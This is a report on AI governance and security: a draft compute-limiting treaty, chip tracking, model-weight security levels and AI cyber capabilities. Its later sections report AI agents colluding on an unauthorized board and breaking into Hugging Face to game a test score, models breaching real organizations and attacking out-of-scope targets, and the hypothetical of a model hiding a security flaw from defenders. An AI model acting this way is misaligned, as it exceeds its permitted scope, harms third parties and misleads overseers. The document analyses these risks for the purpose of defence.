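Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit how much computation anyone may use to train a model. The treaty's other controls are mainly meant to enforce that limit. Monitors would follow each new AI chip from fabrication through packaging and sale until the buyer installed it in a declared data center. Factories that monitors could not track would have to stop making AI chips. Chip companies would have to reveal a good deal about their production and customers. Makers of other chips would be less affected, because inspectors can recognize AI chips by their large, fast memory and specialized circuits.

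Governments could instead stop producing AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, point out that production depends on dozens of costly and fragile factories, and that rival states could easily check from outside whether these had stopped. One country might even impose such a halt alone. But the world would lose every use of the new chips, including harmless ones. Whichever option governments choose, their control over production is failing if investigators find new AI chips that no monitored factory has recorded, or if a country outside the coalition builds its own factories.

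For chips already in use, the draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centers could stay where they are if they admitted inspectors. Owners would keep their chips, but those with smaller clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

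Authorities could compare owners' declarations with sales records, look for unusual electricity use, question technicians and pose as black-market buyers. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Even large sites could be disguised as other facilities that use a lot of power, so inspectors might have to visit every aluminum smelter to make sure nobody had converted it into a data center.

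A limit below 16 chips would leave less computing power unmonitored, but inspectors would have to search many more offices and homes. Governments could start with the largest sites and reach the smaller ones over several months, which would be easier for inspectors but would give states more time to hide chips. A gap between the number of chips sold and the number declared is a sign that the search is failing. If manufacturers shipped 500,000 chips to a country that declares 450,000, its government might claim that the other 50,000 broke. The draft therefore counts a broken chip as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction.

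### Checking what the chips run

Inspectors who know where the chips are still have to find out whether the owner is training a new model or running an old one. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange data much faster to train a model than to run one. Inspectors could connect the chips with slow cables, which would let the owner run an existing chatbot but make it impractical to train a new one. They could also install tamper-proof cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. Or they could have the owner declare every job and then rerun a sample. If the owner claimed that a thousand chips spent Tuesday answering questions with an old model, inspectors could put some of the same questions to that model and compare the answers.

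This would let foreign inspectors see commercial and military secrets. The draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, although countries with fewer such sites might consider this unfair. Monitoring devices built into the chips would be less intrusive, but they are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop devices that could withstand a capable state's secret attempts to cheat. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues judged that inspections and continuous monitoring of data centers faced no technical obstacles, but that monitoring through the chip itself had no working prototype.

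If states stop trusting the monitoring, they can turn the chips off and let their rivals check that they stay off. This would be safe, but everyone would lose the use of existing AI. Frequent shutdowns would show that verification was not working.

### Limiting training and research

The draft would ban training any new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer would have to disclose the code and data and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models but could not give any of them more than 10²³ operations of further training.

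The limits on chips and on training support each other. Under fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster of that size could easily break the lower training limit, but would need a long time to break the upper one.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict these before training. They set a low limit on computation instead, to leave a margin for better methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had already used about three times that limit to train its V3 model. A higher limit would allow more useful models but leave less margin. The draft lets officials make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. If middle-band models trained with 10²³ operations kept improving, this would be a warning that methods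 were improving. The coalition's technical director could then lower the limits immediately for thirty days while the leading governments decided whether to keep the change.

To slow this improvement, the treaty would also restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient chips. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to make a limit last. Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

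Officials would interview researchers, follow where they work and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, so a large secret project would be hard to staff unnoticed. Governments should worry if leading researchers disappear from public view or move to countries that refuse interviews. A few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect, and tracking researchers would be of little use once AI systems could do the research themselves.

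The United States restricted nuclear research in a similar way. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, unless the government released it. But building nuclear weapons also requires materials that few people can get, whereas using a better training method may require only a description of it.

### Checking across borders

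A country that limited only its own AI development would have to worry about other countries catching up. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. A treaty limiting AI therefore has to cover nearly every country, and its members need evidence that the others are complying.

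Each country would use its own satellites and spies, and could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. If the coalition's executive council agreed, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted hundreds of inspections under the 1991 START treaty even though they did not trust each other.

But the council would initially consist of the United States and China, and it would have to agree unanimously. Under the draft, each country could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and decide whether the refusal justified leaving the treaty. Military data centers make that decision harder, because even a government with nothing to hide about AI may not want foreigners inside. Repeated refusals would be a sign that verification was breaking down.

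### What export controls have achieved

The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, and most of the practical evidence on whether governments can control where chips go comes from these restrictions.

Smugglers have evaded these controls on a large scale. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. That sum would have bought about 80,000 H100s at 2025 prices, enough for some frontier training runs. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* gives a lower figure of $510 million for the servers that Super Micro employees allegedly sent to China. It counts roughly six American smuggling cases, including one in Texas that involved $160 million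 of chips. Separately, Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 servers worth about $40 million.

These figures cover cases investigators discovered, so they give little idea of the total. Nvidia says the known diversion is negligible compared with the computing power China already has. That may be true of China's economy as a whole, but a treaty to limit training would have to account for any stock of chips large enough for one dangerous run.

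The cases also show how people can fool inspectors. Prosecutors say the Super Micro smugglers showed American inspectors dummy servers and used a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often leave inspections to their own salespeople, who have a reason to keep customers happy. An inspector who only counts servers could report that none were missing after the real ones had left the country.

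The American government has approved the sale of far more chips than these cases involve. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that the government allowed companies to sell about 880,000 chips to Chinese buyers, including Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Reuters dates these approvals to December 2025 through May 2026. The chips may not all have reached China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s there.

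Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad instead of importing them. They lease about 65% of the data center capacity in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to S&P Global figures cited by The Korea Times. In January 2025, the United States announced a worldwide license requirement that would have restricted chip sales to such places, but a new administration declined to enforce it. A replacement came only in November 2026. It requires licenses for sales to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and makes foreign data centers with customers in China and certain other countries identify who uses their chips. A register that recorded only each chip's owner and location would have missed these rentals.

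US law may soon require location tracking for AI chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make chip companies track their advanced processors and tell the government if they suspect diversion. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Companies could comply through inspections, sworn statements or chips that send a signal when they connect to a network. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the signal is the hardest of these to evade, and that a September study by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, also found it the cheapest. A server can check such a signal by timing the chip's reply. If the reply arrives within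 ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light.

The industry disagrees about whether tracking will work. In March 2026 its American trade association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. Nvidia already offers customers software that can report which country a chip is in, and on November 30 it announced that some foreign data centers would have to use a tracking tool. Tracking chips in these cases is easier than tracking chips owned by a hostile government whose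 engineers can take them apart.

Even a perfect tracker would only show where a chip was. Foster plans to propose a stricter law under which advanced chips would need a license to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Scher and colleagues describe an international version, in which chips would stop working unless several countries kept renewing their approval. A country that left the treaty would lose the use of its chips unless its engineers could remove the lock.

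A treaty that included China would have some advantages over export controls, because Chinese authorities would search for hidden chips instead of tolerating their sale. But it would be far more demanding, because governments would have to find clusters as small as three ordinary eight-chip servers. American export controls can slow China's AI industry even if smugglers get thousands of chips through.

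Controls on chips may also weaken the concentration of supply that makes chips easy to control. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that banning sales forces Chinese companies to develop competing chips. He has a commercial interest in selling to China, but if he is right, the controls will eventually produce a second supply chain outside American reach. In response, Barnett proposes restricting the machines that make chips as well. The Match Act, another bill that Congress may attach to the defense package, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling such machines to China. This could delay a second supply chain but probably not prevent one forever.

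### How a limit on training loses its force

A limit on computation weakens as developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. The table shows how many years it would take, at different rates, for the compute needed for a given capability to fall 100-fold. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, this takes log 100 / log g years.

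| Yearly fall in compute needed | What the estimate covers | Years until a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Initial training of small models | 11.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Initial training of the largest models | 5.0 |
| 3-fold | Initial training in general | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.0 |
| 60-fold | Highest estimate Barnett cites | 1.1 |

A 100-fold fall equals the gap between the two limits in the draft treaty. At the threefold rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in 4.2 years, and the owner of an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could train it in a week. At the 60-fold rate, this would happen in little more than a year. Regulators could reduce the number of chips that people may keep without monitoring, but at the threefold rate they would have to cut it from 16 to one in two and a half years.

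Cunningham and colleagues, who collect all but the last of these estimates, warn that figures for the computation behind models since 2024 are uncertain. The slow rate for small models is encouraging because it suggests that some discoveries help mainly those with large clusters. A treaty might also slow progress by limiting experiments. Cunningham and colleagues include an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. But a single discovery can suddenly and sharply reduce the computation needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold, nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate.

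Developers could also link many small clusters over the internet, which is called distributed training. One 16-chip cluster needs two years for 10²⁴ operations, but a hundred of them could do it in about a week if working at a distance didn't make them less efficient. The draft treaty would count the linked clusters as one and prohibit the arrangement, but inspectors would first have to discover it. Governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or permit only smaller clusters. Barnett thinks capable adversaries could hide some of this traffic, and notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups continue to publish more efficient methods of distributed training.

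Inference scaling weakens the limit without any new training. A model may solve a problem in an hour that it can't solve in a minute, so a model trained within the limit could become dangerous when someone runs it for long enough. If this takes thousands of chips, it may only be possible in data centers that inspectors already monitor, but if it takes only a few, inspectors may never know about it.

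Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Rating | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Owners get around chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse verification; governments fail to deter violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Existing chips become impossible to track; new chip production becomes impossible to track; distributed training improves; restrictions on research fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
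| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress continues; new methods or inference scaling make training limits ineffective; someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model; someone releases such a model; a model that can operate without people gets loose |

Everything in the last row involves knowledge or software that people can copy, and a published training method remains available forever. Governments can recover more easily from losing control of hardware. If smugglers take 50,000 chips and governments stop further supplies, most of those chips will wear out or become obsolete within several years. But Barnett warns that if chips spread widely enough, governments may never be able to collect them again.

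The failures can also cause one another. According to Barnett, eight of the other fourteen could lead directly to someone developing a catastrophically dangerous model. He also counts as catastrophically dangerous any model that could greatly speed up the development of a more dangerous successor, even if it could do little harm itself. Nobody knows in advance which training run will produce such a model, so governments may not learn that they waited too long until one has been developed.

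### Why running a model is harder to prevent than training one

All of this applies to training. Once a dangerous model exists, governments also have to control inference, which is much harder. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. Sixteen H100s together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, so even the small clusters that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored could run such a model.

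To prevent people from running it, governments would have to monitor every cluster of that size, or find out what each one was doing. This would be harder than checking for training. Restricting clusters to slow cables would not help, because inference can run on them. An inspector who sees a model write computer code would also have to judge whether the code was for a payroll system or a more capable AI.

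A developer that regretted making a dangerous model could delete it but could not prove it had done so. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips, and developers save more copies as backups during training. If a company handed over a hundred drives and said these were all the copies, a rival government could not be sure that no employee had kept another. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If the developer published the weights, the authorities would have to find everyone who downloaded them. If the weights leaked to only a few people, the authorities might contain the leak but could not confirm that nobody had passed the file on.

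The draft treaty lets people keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think these could obviously do much to help create superintelligence. This may not remain true. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI would accelerate its own development, even with no more researchers or computing power, if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. The index combines scores from many AI tests. Their rough estimate of the increase per point since coding agents appeared is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising. A model could meet Barnett's definition of dangerous well before that threshold is reached, since it would only have to help substantially with building a dangerous successor. The easier task of limiting training may therefore be available for only a short time.

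### Surveillance, concentrated power and lost benefits

Officials who track chips, inspect data centers and interview researchers could abuse these powers. A government might declare that an opposition group's computers were an illegal cluster, or use the interviews to intimidate critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger, but reply that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some research secret, and that narrow powers, transparency and oversight by several countries would reduce abuse. They also argue that surveillance would become more intrusive if governments waited, because they might eventually have to monitor home computers. This is a good argument for starting early only if restrictions on research succeed, because otherwise regulators will want to monitor home computers anyway.

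The treaty would also give the United States and China great power over everyone else's AI. Scher and colleagues argue that the present course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence. That comparison assumes that somebody manages to align it. If nobody can, the people who build it will not control it either, and the alternative to the treaty is that AI has the power. This strengthens the case for a treaty, but it does not protect other countries from the two that run it. In Mohseni's bargaining model, a chokepoint mainly protects those who control it, so other countries have reason to demand seats on the council.

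The last objection is that the world would lose valuable technology. Existing models could keep running, and specialized systems in fields such as medicine could continue to improve under supervision. But general-purpose models would stop improving, possibly for decades, and patients might die of diseases that better models would have helped to cure. Scher and colleagues accept these losses because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. People who think the risk is far lower, or that a halt would not last, will reach a different conclusion.

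Barnett proposes less demanding measures for governments that are not ready to decide. They could count their chips, require location tracking in new ones, limit exports of chipmaking machines, and have small customers rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying chips. These measures would let AI development continue but make it easier to stop later. Algorithms would also keep improving, so if a government did nothing more, in a few years a dangerous model might be able to run on the few chips it had failed to track.

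## Securing model weights and the systems AI could attack

Limits on chips matter less once somebody has copied a dangerous model and found a few unmonitored servers to run it on. Cybersecurity can help in two ways. Developers can keep the model's weights from leaving their machines, and everyone else can make their computers hard to break into, so that an AI looking for servers, money or influence finds little it can use. A handful of companies could protect the weights, but protecting other computers involves every bank, hospital and power company.

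### RAND's five security levels

RAND (2024) defined five security levels for model weights, each based on the strongest attacker that a system at that level should stop. Developers and their critics now use this scale to discuss weight security. RAND first interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and seizing the building with soldiers. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets.

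| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
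| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outbound data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A leading state can run more than 100 SL4 operations a year, but only a handful of SL5 operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares an SL5 attacker to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and know techniques years ahead of public research.

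In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5. Its experts also disagreed about what the higher levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So a company that carried out every SL5 measure still would not know how safe its weights were.

The scale ranks human attackers. A misaligned model is an unusual insider because it already runs on the developer's computers, and the developer may have asked it to write much of the code there. Thiergart and colleagues say that defenses against such a model overlap substantially with defenses against states, but their first draft includes no measures specific to it. The overlap is convincing for theft, because a barrier that stops a spy from sending out a file also stops a model from sending itself out. It is less convincing for harm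 a model could do from inside, such as sabotaging experiments or planting a flaw in the company's security software.

### Making the weights slow to steal

Weights are much larger than most of what a model produces, so defenders can slow their theft by limiting how much data leaves the network. Over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second, a thief could copy a 1-terabyte model in about 2.2 hours. If hardware at the edge of the network lets out only 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 100 days, assuming the thief can use the whole allowance. A thief who could hide only a tenth of that amount among legitimate traffic would need nearly three years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete. The cap slows the theft even if nobody detects it, and 100 days also gives the security team many chances to notice.

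Ten gigabytes is about 1.7 billion words of text, which is plenty for a company's researchers but not for a popular chatbot. A chatbot that sent 1,000 words a day to each of 100 million people would need an allowance of about 600 gigabytes a day, and a thief who could use all of it would have the weights in under two days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about caps, perhaps because each side was right about a different kind of system. Some considered caps extremely useful and nearly free of inconvenience, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

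A company that uses its most dangerous model only for its own research can set a low cap. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have this case in mind. They would keep the weights in an isolated enclave inside a larger network with no outside connections, and allow the enclave to run only software the company has tested and approved. To save bandwidth, the company could remove the model's long reasoning before sending out its answers. The strongest model could also send out short research plans for weaker models to carry out.

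The protection weakens as files get smaller. Developers often save memory by storing a model's numbers less precisely. A thief who used this method to shrink the file to a quarter of its size would need 25 days to steal it instead of 100. Algorithmic progress has the same effect if it lets a smaller model do the same work. A thief could steal a dangerous model of 100 gigabytes in ten days. The developer could lower the cap, but would eventually have too little bandwidth left for useful answers.

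A thief can also avoid the network by carrying the weights out on a portable drive. The draft standard therefore requires a second person to be present in sensitive areas and bans wireless devices there. But it also makes developers move large files between enclaves on encrypted drives, which could themselves be stolen, and it may make training one model across several sites infeasible. Thieves may not need the file, because they could train an imitation on the model's answers or learn how the developer built it, though a rival would still need the chips to use that knowledge. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to pass on some of this know-how.

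### Where developers stand in 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, protects its most capable models under a standard called ASL-3, a level on the company's own scale that differs from RAND's SL3. Anthropic describes more than 100 security controls, including a preliminary cap on outbound data and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. The controls mainly target non-state attackers. The policy behind the standard (Anthropic 2023, revised several times since) does not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

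In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, according to its *Previous goals*, it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although it had not focused on physical security to the same extent. It had also built a prototype that checks whether an answer comes from a particular set of weights, which could reveal that an intruder had altered or replaced the model.

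OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would require its strictest security for all work involving Astra, its newest model, and for other cybersecurity work. It acknowledged that a significant number of these projects had stopped until it could move them to more secure environments. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends security from roughly SL2 to SL4, with the highest level for models that do AI research almost without people. AI Lab Watch, a site that follows developers' safety practices, objects that these are only recommendations and that the company gives no details of how it would carry them out.

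None of this reliably shows where a company falls on RAND's scale. A speaker in *Security*, a talk about data centers and model weights, says companies do not publish their levels. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading developers are at about SL3. If so, they can probably protect their weights from criminals but not from a determined state.

Even that estimate may be too generous, because attackers' capabilities have changed since 2024. RAND assumed that only states were likely to have large supplies of previously unknown software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A criminal group with such a model, or the model itself if it were misaligned, would have an ability that the SL3 measures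 were not designed to withstand.

Developers' security improvements may also come too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it does not aim to broadly improve its security until July 2027. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If AI can do this work by early 2027 and developers reach SL5 on that schedule, the world's most valuable models will spend a year or more behind defenses that a state could get through.

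Competition gives companies little reason to improve security faster. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that each additional layer of security costs a company much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to society, and that SL5 requires powers and facilities that only governments have. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi notes that the company's 2026 policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. But Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot commit to following them on its own. A government could remove the competitive disadvantage of stronger security by requiring the same level of every developer or by paying part of the cost.

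Outsiders can also misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026, a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to access models they were not supposed to use. One of these was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users because of its hacking ability. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the contractors could reach it for about two weeks. Nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned about the problem only because an outsider reported it, and then contained it within 90 minutes.

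### What decides whether attackers or defenders gain more

Even if every developer reached SL5, customers would still want AI agents that can use the internet, so a misaligned agent could try to break into other people's computers without moving its weights. Those computers also need protection from criminals. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite analyses by AI companies, which found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in real cyberattacks.

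AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws. Defenders have an advantage because they can read their own code, test changes and repair what they find, whereas attackers often have to probe a program from outside. But an attacker may need only one flaw. If a program has 200 flaws and its owner finds and repairs 95% of them, ten remain. An attacker with a similar model, who has a 5% chance of finding each of the ten, has a 40% chance of finding at least one. With a better model that has a 50% chance of finding each, the attacker's chance rises to 99.9%. The owner's repairs therefore help a great deal against an attacker with a similar model but hardly at all against one with a much better model.

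The owner then has to install the repairs, and many owners are slow to do so. Between 2015 and 2018, criminals used a program called SamSam to extort $5.9 million through flaws that were publicly known by 2012. The intruders who broke into the password company LastPass started with a flaw that had had a repair available for more than two years. RAND, which describes both cases, also cites a survey in which automated scans found known security problems on about 40% of websites. If AI finds flaws ten times as fast but organizations install repairs no faster, the number of known, unrepaired flaws will grow. Publishing a repair can also help attackers break into systems that don't have it yet, because they can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

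Some systems never have their security flaws fixed. The manufacturer of a hospital scanner may have gone out of business, or a factory may be unwilling to stop production to update a controller that still works. If 99% of a million devices receive an update, anyone who knows the flaw can still attack the other 10,000. AI could help defenders by rewriting old software, but somebody would still have to pay for the work, test it and switch the machine off to install it.

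Developers can also give defenders early access to new models, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. OpenAI plans to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions first to a small group of testers and then more widely through Daybreak Blue, its program for defenders. If attackers get a comparable model six months later, defenders have six months to find flaws, write repairs and persuade people to install them. If a repair takes three months, a flaw found in the fifth month will still be open when attackers get their model. The best measure of such a program is therefore how many machines have received repairs, because defenders could find many flaws while most users remained exposed.

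Early access has to be narrow enough to keep attackers out, but a narrow program leaves out most defenders. A small water company with two computer technicians is unlikely to be among the first testers. If it uses the public version, the safeguards may interrupt its work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this could happen to legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. The safeguards also miss some prohibited cybersecurity requests. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times with Astra would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer.

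These programs help less if the attacker is the model itself. Defenders can get access to Mythos Preview or Astra before other customers, but a misaligned model has its abilities as soon as it acquires them in training. Defenders get a head start over the model only if the developer keeps it isolated while they use it to repair their systems.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute has measured how far models can get through a network on their own. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take it over, beginning with exploring the network, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them all. In April 2026 the testers gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack, with a limit of 100 million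 tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt.

Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview could not finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which focuses on controlling industrial equipment, but the part where it got stuck involved ordinary computers. A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

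Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three to six could be luck. The first completion of Cooling Tower is stronger evidence of progress. The results may understate what the models can do, because Mythos Preview was still improving with more tokens when it reached the limit. An attacker can also try repeatedly, and at a success rate of 30%, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time.

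In a real network, though, the first failed attempt might alert someone. The simulated networks had no human defenders and lacked common defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It plans to add active monitoring and defenders who respond during the attack.

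The institute has repeatedly underestimated how fast models are improving. In November 2025 it estimated that their cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. Capabilities would grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though this might have been a one-time jump. An organization that takes a year to install a security patch would have trouble keeping up at either rate.

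### Intrusions into real systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents took part in the test. OpenAI was supposed to have isolated them from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Nobody had given them a hostile aim, and they attacked Hugging Face in order to do well on the test.

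The intrusion lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) reports that the company discovered on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI did not know about the hack until a week after it happened. OpenAI's monitoring therefore did not stop the attack, which ended before the company knew about it. A week is a long delay with AI, because 700 agents running day and night do more than 13 years of work between them in that time.

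OpenAI then contained the agents, deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role, added monitoring, isolated its test environments more strictly and paused some training. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. Some of the breaches happened as early as April, about three months before the disclosure. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

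Both companies were testing their models' ability to attack, which requires asking for dangerous behavior and relying on the test environment to contain it. Isolating these environments properly should prevent many such accidents with modest effort. The slow discovery is harder to excuse. In the contractor case, Anthropic responded within 90 minutes once it knew, but it took weeks to find out, and then only through a tip. The Hugging Face agents did not keep the attack secret from their victim. A misaligned AI that planned carefully would presumably hide better, so the time from intrusion to discovery is one of the most useful numbers developers could publish. If outsiders keep noticing intrusions before the developer does, the developer's monitoring is failing.

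After the incident, OpenAI used off-limits decoy targets to test whether its models would stay within their assigned tasks when the tasks were difficult. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of comparable tests without production safeguards, whereas Astra stayed within its task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that in a later test by the AI Security Institute, an early version of Astra, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters off, completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of simulated runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Astra looked more restrained than GPT-5.6 Sol in the first test but much less restrained in the second,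 so neither result is a good basis for trusting it with a real network.

### Defending systems with models nobody trusts

Defenders will probably need AI to keep up with AI attackers, and the best tools are the models they have reason to fear. For example, Anthropic built an automated system to look for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The system matched or beat the best human entry from a prize program in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where the program took weeks or months. But Anthropic is becoming less certain that such models are safe. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

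How much a defender has to trust a model depends on the task. Suppose a power company asks a model to examine its control software. If the model reports a flaw, an engineer can run a demonstration and watch the program fail. If the model also writes a repair, the engineer can test whether the flaw is gone, but has to read the new code carefully in case it contains another. If the model reports that the rest of the program is sound, the engineer has no simple way to check, and a misaligned model could report nine of the ten flaws it finds and hide the last one to exploit later.

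The company could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by having a second model examine the same program. Say the first model finds 60 flaws and the second finds 50, with 40 in common, for 70 in total. The second model found 40 of the first model's 60, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the flaws, the program has about 75, and both models missed about five. This estimate is useful only if the models search independently. Models trained on similar data may overlook the same flaws, and misaligned models might deliberately leave out the same ones. Either would make the estimate too low. The company could also plant flaws to see whether a model reports them, but a capable model might recognize the planted ones.

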